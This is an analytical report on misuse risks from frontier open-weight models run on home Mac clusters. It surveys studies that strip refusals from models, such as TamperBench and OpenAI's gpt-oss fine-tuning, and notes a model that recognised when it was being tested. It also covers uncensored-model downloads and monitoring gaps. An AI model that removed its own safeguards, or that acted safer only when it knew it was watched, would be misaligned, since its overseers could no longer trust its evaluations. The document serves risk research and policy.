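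Anyone who already owned four 512-gigabyte Macs could have tried K3 as soon as its weights came out. New buyers had to wait until late November, more than seven months after Mythos Preview, for Apple to deliver the 512-gigabyte version again. For the cheaper clusters, a six-month lag behind Mythos Preview would end in October 2026. Muse Spark Open came out that month, but it scored below K3 on the shared index, and K3 succeeded only once. Ergo, released in December, is a more likely candidate for catching up.

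Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months puts the date for a single gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. That is probably too early, because Epoch AI based its estimate on exam questions and votes on chat answers, and open models tend to fall further behind on long attacks.

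## Laboratory tests of safeguards and dangerous capabilities

A self-run model can help an attacker only if it has the necessary ability and doesn't refuse. Capability lag concerns only ability. Users can undo safety training, so tests of an unmodified model may not reliably predict what it will do for someone determined to misuse it.

### Removing refusals from 21 small models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a standard set of tests for safeguard removal, built by researchers at the University of Waterloo, the AI security non-profit FAR.AI and several other institutions. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, about 7,500 attempts in all.

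An automatic grader scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on the MMLU-Pro exam. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90.

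The exam condition matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. Without it, one 8-billion-parameter model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with every request, but its answers are unlikely to help a criminal much. Even with the condition, the test is limited because the grader judged whether an answer was convincing, not whether it would work.

Five of the 21 models were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The best of them lowered the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from failing to follow the required answer format.

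Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven published defences on three models, and none withstood attack. Their results suggest why such defences can seem effective when first published. One defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but against the full-strength attack the score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning the defence.

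Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Two of the nine methods trained models only on harmless material, as a company might when adapting a model for its own business, and these too made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Whether size protects a model

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the 21 models as among the most popular, but none has more than 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Muse Spark Open.

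In the team's preliminary tests, two larger models showed no sign of resisting the same attack better than smaller ones. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter relative. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the small Llama model. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 1%.

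The evidence on frontier-scale models is more limited but points the same way. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, July 2026) describes experiments that removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Modifying a model that large takes more skill and hardware than modifying a small one, and may do more damage to the model's abilities. But once one person has succeeded and shared the modified copy, an attacker with a desktop cluster can download it without having the skill or equipment to make it.

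### How much models refuse before anyone modifies them

Removing a safeguard makes less difference if it was weak to begin with. One of the Mistral models in TamperBench scored 0.64 for harmfulness before tampering and 0.90 afterwards.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorist use of the internet, found weak refusals in larger models too. In July 2026 it published a pilot benchmark of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, based on nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Changing only the stated reason for a request could raise the share of requests answered from 17% to 42%.

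The organisation estimated uplift by comparing the answers with what automated web searches found for the same requests. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what the searches found. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answon chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that went further than the searches.

The sample included two modified models that third parties had already put online, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model gave the same number of answers, leaving these two out would reduce the share of helpful answers from a third to no less than 28%, so they don't account for most of the problem. Openness doesn't explain most of it either, since the two safest models as released were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi.

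The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each request was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably have got more help. But a web search is a weak stand-in for what a committed person could learn from books, videos and acquaintances, and a more helpful answer does not necessarily make an attack more successful.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

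Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the dangerous information remains in the model. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Hossain and colleagues deliberately did not study this approach, so their result applies to refusals and not to every safeguard.

In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering as a safeguard. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers found no loss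 of ability on unrelated subjects.

This is the most encouraging result for open-weight models, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An agent on a desktop cluster can search the web or read a folder of scientific papers, so filtering protects best against people who can't find the right documents themselves.

Filtering may also work less well at frontier scale. A model with a hundred times as many parameters might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has learned. Training such a model twice, with and without filtering, would cost far more than most researchers can afford, so only the large developers are likely to test this.

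Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data. A developer can omit papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good biology tutor, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. A model built for coding agents can hardly work well without that knowledge.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

A developer can find out what an attacker might achieve with a model by trying the attack before release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. The hacking training used competition puzzles in which the solver has to break into a computer system.

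The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. The modified gpt-oss was slightly better than existing open-weight models at some biology tasks, but it didn't go far beyond what the best of them could do. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored nearly as well without any special training. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the weights.

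The design has a great advantage over testing a model as released. Few criminals have OpenAI's training methods or computers, so a failure by OpenAI is good evidence that most attackers would fail too, at least at first. It is weaker evidence about later years, because better search tools or training methods can improve a downloaded model long after release.

This result is now out of date. The larger gpt-oss model has about a seventh as many parameters as Muse Spark Open, and open-weight models are now far more capable than o3. OpenAI's comparison with other open models also has a weakness that grows over time. If every developer checks only whether its release is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small increases in danger can lead to a model that nobody would have released in one step.

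### Tests of the 2026 models

Government tests of newer open-weight models have focused on hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking AISI's simulated network, so removing them might not make this kind of misuse much easier.

The hacking tests are fairly realistic because a simulated network runs the same kind of software as a real one, and the model either gets in or doesn't. But a real attacker also has to find a way into a network, avoid its defenders and profit from the break-in without being caught.

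Biology tests are less realistic. They mostly consist of questions about experiments, including how to work out why one has gone wrong. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models in biology comes from tests of this kind. A high score means that the model can give good advice, but not necessarily that a beginner could carry it out.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials directly test how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

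In an early trial in January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students how someone might create a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Differences that small could easily have been due to chance.

Newer models did better at planning. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The groups were small and the uncertainty was about 13 percentage points either way, but a 38-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from early 2026, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without them on computer-based biology tasks.

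Laboratory work produced a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also from early 2026, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless procedures that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Among those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

The result is somewhat reassuring about beginners working with mid-2025 models, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62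 times.

These studies probably reached different results because carrying out a model's plan takes hands-on skill that the model can't supply. This limitation may shrink as models get better at interpreting photographs of failed experiments and coaching people through the next attempt.

Trials cannot recruit real attackers. Volunteers work for a fixed time on tasks chosen for them, and most probably stop caring when the payment ends. An attacker might spend a year on one goal, or might be too disorganised to spend a week on it. Trial results are also averages, whereas the risk of a catastrophe depends mainly on a few unusually capable and malicious people. A model that did not help most users could still be dangerous if it solved the one problem holding back a trained biologist.

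The trials also do not show how much uplift a desktop cluster adds. They used GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, which are closed models, although the lag between closed and open-weight models implies that open-weight models with similar scores followed. The uplift from a self-run model would depend on whether the alternative is a web search, a hosted model that usually refuses, or a hosted model whose refusals can be overcome by prompting.

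### Muse Spark in April 2026

Meta had to make a release decision with evidence of this kind. It had stood out among American companies for its open-weight Llama models, which it began releasing in February 2023. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a year in which Meta's commitment to open weights became less clear. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the model was not suitable for open release.

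In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta judged that without safeguards the model probably fell into the "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Specifically, Meta could not rule out that a public release could materially contribute to the threats described in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to deploy. This is a weaker finding than showing that the model would enable someone to make a weapon, but it meant that Meta could deploy Muse Spark only with safeguards that brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

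The report also compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that Meta thinks an attacker must complete to make a working weapon.

| Score on Meta's bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

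Anyone could already download a model that equalled or beat Muse Spark on two of the three measures. The marginal risk of releasing Muse Spark's weights might therefore have been much lower than the label "high risk" suggests, except perhaps for chemical weapons. But the same table could also support the conclusion that the downloadable model should not have been released.

Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk "moderate or lower" because the model was well behind its competitors. It solved 65% of the tasks in CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. It completed none of ten longer attack scenarios.

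Several safeguards that made the April launch acceptable depended on Meta running the model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering, safety training and product guardrails, and the April report adds user monitoring.

| Safeguard in April 2026 | What happens to it when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | It stays, though the user can supply missing information |
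| Trained refusals | They stay until someone removes them |
| Guardrails in the product | They no longer apply |
| Detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring | They no longer apply |

Data filtering alone can't have been enough, because Meta ran its capability tests on the trained model, after any filtering had taken effect, and still couldn't rule out high risk.

Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous biology requests in one test and over 99% of requests about chemical agents in another, both higher rates than those of the competitors Meta tested. But Meta measured these rates on the deployed system, with its additional protections, and not on the bare model that a download would contain. In a general test, Muse Spark gave disallowed answers 44.6% of the time to attackers who adapted their approach over several turns of conversation, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

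Muse Spark's output also often mentioned that the model was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates AI models, found the highest rate of such awareness it had seen. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the scores may overstate its safety. Meta's follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities or used in the launch decision.

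### Muse Spark Open in October

In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* again put the model in the "high risk" category before safeguards. Meta launched version 1.2 with closed weights in August and promised five days later to open them, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). At the same time, Meta announced an independent board structure for release decisions. It also released the weights of the much smaller Muse Glimmer, whose chemical and biological risk it rated as moderate or lower in *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

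Meta promised the release two months before it published its safety case for Muse Spark Open. It may have done enough internal testing by August to be confident, but a company that has publicly promised a release is under pressure to find it safe.

On 15 October, Meta said it had evaluated the open model under its framework and the model "met the thresholds" for release. Meta mentioned strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, referred readers to the model card for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report soon. The announcement gives no rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, which was the central finding in April.

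The clearest change between the two decisions is the extra safety training. According to PyTorch, Meta added it to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without guardrails around it. This addresses a weakness of the April version and should help against people who download the model and ask it for something dangerous. TamperBench gives little reason to expect the training to stop someone who modifies the weights, although that study did not test a model of this size.

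The model had also changed. Meta tuned version 1.2 for coding and for long tasks with software tools. This tuning is unlikely to have made the model worse at biology and probably made it better at hacking, so the low hacking scores from April are out of date.

The rules may have changed too. The April decision was based on the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, while the October announcement cites the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Only the name may be different, as Meta had renamed the policy before, when it replaced the Frontier AI Framework. But a model that meets the thresholds in October would not necessarily have met those applied to Muse Spark in April.

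Finally, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, and K3 scored higher than Muse Spark Open on general tests. If Meta weighed marginal risk, the case for keeping Muse Spark closed was weaker in October than in April. Meta does not make this argument in its announcement. Kitson reports Wang's public explanation, which concerns the company's best models, such as Muse Wonder, which Meta generally keeps closed for security and performance reasons.

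The most important open question is whether Meta tested a modified copy. The announcement doesn't mention any test with the refusals removed, or any attempt to train the model for harm as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though Meta may have run such tests. If Meta found that the model's underlying abilities were below the threshold, the decision also holds for modified copies. If it relied on refusals to bring a high-risk model below the threshold, the decision holds only for unmodified copies.

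The April report shows how much it can matter where a model is used. Meta tested whether Muse Spark would carry out harmful tasks using software tools. It treated the results as a baseline for the future, because most of the attacks it tested were impossible in the Meta AI app. In one of these tests, AgentHarm, Muse Spark complied with 26% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark Open is meant for work that uses software tools, and its users can connect it to any tools they like.

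## Observed use and misuse of self-run models

Large numbers of people run open-weight models on their own machines, and many choose versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Most of these models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The best-documented misuse involves hosted models, partly because the companies that host them monitor their use.

### Machines that anyone could reach

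SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched the internet for machines running Ollama, a popular free program for using open-weight models. It worked with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 machines in 130 countries, found over 293 days of scanning, apparently between March and December 2025.

A scan of this kind sends a short request to one internet address after another and records which ones reply as Ollama would. The reply can list the installed models and their sizes, and sometimes the standing instructions the owner gave them. It doesn't include anyone's conversations.

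By default, Ollama replies only to programs on the same computer. The scan therefore found only machines whose owners had changed that setting, whether on purpose or by mistake. It also missed machines running other software, such as the Mac clusters that Geerling and Apple tested, which it would not have found even if they had been open to the internet.

The total overstates how many machines were available at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. Some of those seen only once may be duplicates, because home internet connections often change address.

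China had a little over 30% of the machines, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the United States and Germany were also among the countries with the most. SentinelLABS traced 32% of the machines to the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telephone and home broadband networks. It could not classify 16%.

The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of machines, and models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were nearly as common. The most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2.

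SentinelLABS found 201 machines, about one in 870, with standing instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum, because outsiders can't see the instructions on many machines. It is also a poor measure of safeguard removal, because people can remove safeguards without such instructions by altering a model's weights, and the scan did not test whether the models would refuse any requests.

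Many of the exposed machines had no password, so a criminal could also send work to one while the owner paid for the electricity. Any record of the prompts would be on the computer of someone who knew nothing about the crime. SentinelLABS describes this risk but doesn't document a case of it.

### Downloads of modified models

Download counts roughly indicate demand for models without safeguards. On 2 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters. Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that versions modified to stop refusing requests had over 10 million downloads within about a week. Three versions accounted for nearly all of those downloads.

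Ten million downloads doesn't mean 10 million users, because one person may try several versions, a rented server may download the model again each time it starts, and automated tests add to the count. The most popular version, from the company Atomic Chat, had about 4.3 million downloads. If each had transferred the 24-gigabyte file that the company advertises, the total would be about 100 million gigabytes in under a week. That is a huge amount of traffic for one model, so many of the downloads were probably partial or involved smaller files.

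Download counts can also be too low. One download can serve a whole company, and nobody counts the copies that people pass on privately.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts published models instead of downloads. People deliberately removed the safeguards from 3,471 models and published them on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others then made 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home. The number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after November 2025, when a free tool made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command. 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the models from their web pages, and no human checked the results.

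An earlier count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) was much higher, at 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had over a million downloads each. But the count included models that never had safeguards to remove. One of these, the original Mistral 7B, had over 19 million downloads, and most of the people who downloaded it probably just wanted a good small model.

People who download modified models can become victims themselves. In November 2026, malspark scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" ones that someone had rigged to infect users' computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that they had 2,428 downloads.

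### How many people run the largest models at home

Small models dominate both the scan and the download counts, but neither shows how many people run frontier-scale models at home. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of those that 10a Labs found. Atomic Chat says its version of Qwen4-35B runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest Mac Studio has 32 times as much.

Modified copies of much larger models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July. By 11 November, these included an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released a week earlier. Someone with four 512-gigabyte Macs could probably run that copy.

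There is less evidence that many people run very large models on home clusters. The long waits for a Mac Studio suggest strong demand, but film editors and programmers buy these machines too. SentinelLABS finished scanning at about the time Apple released its fast link, so its figures could not show any growth in home clusters since then. The best reason to think such clusters are rare is probably the price, since few hobbyists will spend over $40,000 to run a model they can rent cheaply.

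### What people use modified models for

Much of the demand seems to come from programmers. OpenUncensored, which made one of the popular Qwen versions, also sells access to models on its own servers, and it analysed 150,292 requests from 157 paying customers. Coding tools and other agents sent 54% of the requests, and developers building the models into software sent 34%. Chat, role-play and creative writing together made up about 1%.

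OpenUncensored suggested that these customers switched because mainstream models sometimes refuse routine tasks, such as using security tools or handling sensitive files. This is plausible, but the company has an interest in making its customers look respectable. It doesn't store prompts, so it can't know what the agents were doing. People who pay for a hosted service may also differ from people who download a model to keep their prompts private.

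10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, that use or recommend uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37%, document-processing tools 16% and cybersecurity tools 16%. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, a category that covers tools for hacking and fraud as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. A security tool, for example, may help a company test its own network.

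Publishing an application doesn't mean that anyone has used it to commit a crime. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 "stars" (roughly equivalent to bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. Only nine were dedicated malware generators.

The machines in the SentinelLABS scan also look fairly ordinary. Nearly half could use software tools, and some had the combination of models that people use to search their own documents. Offices and hobbyists have obvious uses for both, but a criminal could use the same set-up and it would look the same in the scan.

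Many people use uncensored models without running them themselves. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that offered such models as a service, mainly for erotic role-play, uncensored chat and help with hacking. Some supplied sexual content involving children. One site, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Customers of such sites get a model with fewer refusals, but without the privacy of running it themselves.

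### Attackers who use hosted models

Google's threat reports describe misuse of its hosted model, Gemini, in detail. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) covered government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A North Korean group used Gemini to profile defence companies and look up salaries for particular technical jobs, which helped it pose as a recruiter. A Chinese group asked for help with code and research several days a week, and Gemini refused some of its requests. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to these groups.

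Other companies have found similar cases on their own servers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company noticed the activity, investigated and banned the accounts.

The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. The advertisement suggests that criminals see privacy as a selling point, yet the people behind Xanthorox evidently found it easier to misuse commercial models than to run their own. Google says this is typical of criminals who try to develop custom models.

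An attacker can also use an open-weight model that someone else runs. Google Cloud describes PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian government hackers used in June 2025. It used a model to generate commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could see and block the requests.

### Signs of attackers running models themselves

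A widely reported example of malware that used a self-run model turned out to be a research experiment rather than an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. (Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment.) PromptLock wrote scripts using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that it reached through Ollama. ESET had found the program on a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment.

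The experiment shows that malware can use a small open-weight model without an AI provider. ESET could study the program because somebody had uploaded it, and could identify the model from the code. If an attacker had used the same model at home to write ordinary ransomware, the finished program might have contained no trace of the model.

Some criminal services have used open-weight models with no safeguards. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by some of Lin's team, identified the models behind several malicious AI services. Two projects used Pygmalion-13B, and another service used an uncensored version of Llama 2. Both models were worse at writing malicious code and phishing messages than two older OpenAI models that the team also classed as uncensored. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then.

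Criminals also discuss among themselves how to do this. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* covering the first half of 2026 says that individual criminals increasingly run automated tools locally. This is suggestive at best, because Flashpoint sells information about such threats and "automated tools" could include software that relies on a hosted model.

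Sometimes investigators can tell that an attacker used AI but not where the model ran. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described an attack program that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker and that criminals had planned to use against many targets at once. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, because the code was laid out as neatly as a textbook example and included an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini. Investigators can't tell from the code alone whether the criminals used another company's hosted model or ran one on their own computer.

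Attackers' own computers can provide better evidence. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected from the logs of programs such as Claude Code and Cursor on attackers' machines. The analysis covers cloud-based AI, but the same method could expose the use of a self-run model if the attacker's software kept a log. Attackers could prevent this by turning logging off or deleting the records, but many are not careful enough to do so.

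### Why self-run misuse is harder to see

The number of known cases depends on how many there are and on how likely each one is to come to light:

> known cases ≈ actual cases × chance of detection

Suppose 200 attackers use hosted models and another 200 run their own. If providers notice 40% of the first group and investigators notice 1% of the second, there will be 80 known hosted cases and two known self-run ones, even though actual misuse is the same in both groups. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

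| Evidence | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's records | Show prompts, including failed attempts | Don't exist |
| The attacker's computer | May hold a log of prompts | May hold a log of prompts and the model itself |
| Malware that contacts a model | Often reveals which service it uses | May reveal the model or the address of the machine |
| The style of finished code | Can suggest that AI helped | Can suggest that AI helped, but not where it ran |
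| Criminal advertisements | Show what sellers claim | Show what sellers claim |

Providers also see misuse much earlier. Google could report that Gemini had refused a Chinese group's requests, even though the refused requests harmed nobody. When someone fails to get useful help from a self-run model, there is no victim to complain and usually no reason for the police to investigate. Misuse of self-run models tends to become visible only after it has caused harm, and even then investigators may never learn that AI was involved.

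Monitoring of hosted models also misses some misuse. Google found malware called HONESTCUE that, while running, requested pieces of code from Gemini, and each request looked harmless out of context. The true number of hosted misuse cases is therefore also higher than the known number, though probably by a smaller factor than for self-run models.

For these reasons, a short list of self-run cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare. It isn't evidence that the misuse is common either, and there are some reasons to think that most attackers have preferred hosted models. In May 2026, Google described criminals using automated systems to register accounts and get anonymous access to the premium versions of hosted models. They would be unlikely to do this if a free download worked as well for them. Google is likely to see more of the criminals who want hosted models than of those who don't,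 but the Xanthorox case also suggests that attackers prefer hosted models.

That preference may weaken as small models improve. An article in Lawfare describes an unskilled hacker who gave vague instructions to hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and let them do most of the technical work. The article argues that the same person could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6 on a local computer, because straightforward hacking no longer needs the best models. One version of Qwen 3.6 has 27 billion parameters, so this attacker would not need a cluster. However, the argument is about what is possible, and the hacker chose hosted models.

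Desktop clusters, especially those built from the newest Macs, have also had little time to appear in crime reports. Police may need months to seize and examine a computer, and a court case can take years. If someone had used one of these clusters for a serious crime in its first few weeks, the public would probably not know yet.

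## Which monitoring and controls still work for self-run models

Police may need months to connect a crime with a computer in someone's home, so controls that take effect earlier would be valuable. Most current controls work through a company that trains the model, hosts it or sells the chips, but someone who has already bought the machines and downloaded the weights no longer needs those companies.

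### Monitoring by the provider

Besides filtering requests and closing accounts, the provider of a hosted model can check who a customer is before opening an account, as banks do. Its staff can look back through logs of weeks of requests that each seemed harmless, then look for the same person's other accounts and call the police. The provider can do none of this when people run the model themselves.

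Developers can still monitor a model before they release the weights. Casper and colleagues call for more research on staged deployment, in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its plans for safeguards and release. Meta had a chance to do this with Muse Spark 1.2, which it hosted for about two months before publishing the weights. People who plan serious harm may wait until they can run the model privately, but the developer can still act on any misuse it finds before release.

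Provider monitoring also still covers the most capable models. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best company-hosted ones on broad tests and four to seven months behind on hacking, so anyone who wants the newest abilities has to use a company's servers. This in effect delays unsupervised access to each new ability by the length of the lag, though the value of the delay depends on how defenders use the time.

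### Thresholds for training

Several laws and proposals use the amount of arithmetic in a model's training as a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

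Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 84 billion operations per token for Muse Spark Open. Four Macs generating 36.73 tokens per second all year would perform about 10²⁰ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the European Union's training threshold of 10²⁵. A training threshold would therefore not apply to the cluster even if it counted running as well as training.

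The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for any run above 10²² FLOP.

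Four M5 Ultra machines training a model at half their peak speed would take about 16 months to reach 10²² FLOP and 135 years to reach 10²⁴. Under the draft treaty, their owners could run any model that fits in the machines' memory. Removing a model's safeguards counts as training under its definition, but normally takes far too little computation to need approval.

Scher and colleagues accept this gap. They think it is infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, though they think governments could prevent large modifications. They also say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would be more invasive. They wrote this in November 2025, before Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open was released.

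### Four Macs and a limit on unmonitored chips

A second rule in the draft treaty applies to hardware regardless of how it is used. Any cluster with more than 16 "H100-equivalents" would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. (The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.) A cluster exceeds the limit if either its computing speed or its accelerator memory is greater than that of 16 H100s.

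Four M5 Ultra machines could together perform an estimated 468 trillion operations per second, or about 117 trillion each. EXO Labs gives about 26 trillion for the M3 Ultra, and Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's peak computing speed for AI.

Tests of a related chip give a similar result. *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS* (2026) reports 17 to 19.6 trillion operations per second for the matrix units of Apple's M6, which has 12 graphics cores. The M5 Ultra has up to 80 cores of the previous generation, each about 8% slower by Apple's figures. This implies 105 to 121 trillion operations per second for the 80-core version.

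| | One H100 | Four 256 GB Macs | Four 512 GB Macs | Draft treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | 989 | 468 | 468 | 15,824 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,280 |
| Approximate price | $31,000 | $43,196 | $89,196 | $500,000 |

Four Macs have less than half the computing speed of one H100, or about 3% of the speed the treaty would allow. It would take 136 Macs to exceed that limit. But the four larger machines have as much memory as 25 H100s, which is 60% more than the treaty would allow.

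Whether the treaty would cover them depends on whether unified memory counts as accelerator memory, and the definition is unclear on this. The four larger machines would have over 1,500 gigabytes even if only the share that macOS probably recommends for the graphics unit were counted. The four smaller machines are under the limit however memory is counted, but they can also run Muse Spark Open.

This mismatch arises because Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to stop people from secretly training a model across many small clusters. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and reasoned that very few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips. That was reasonable for H100s, but four of the largest Macs cost less than $100,000.

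Scher and colleagues say the limit might need to fall to eight H100-equivalents. The memory limit would then be 640 gigabytes, which could cover either of the clusters in the table and the pair of Macs that Meta advertised. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The numbers are still useful because they show that a limit based on speed would miss a desktop cluster by a wide margin, while one based on memory might include it.

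### Why a small cluster is hard to notice

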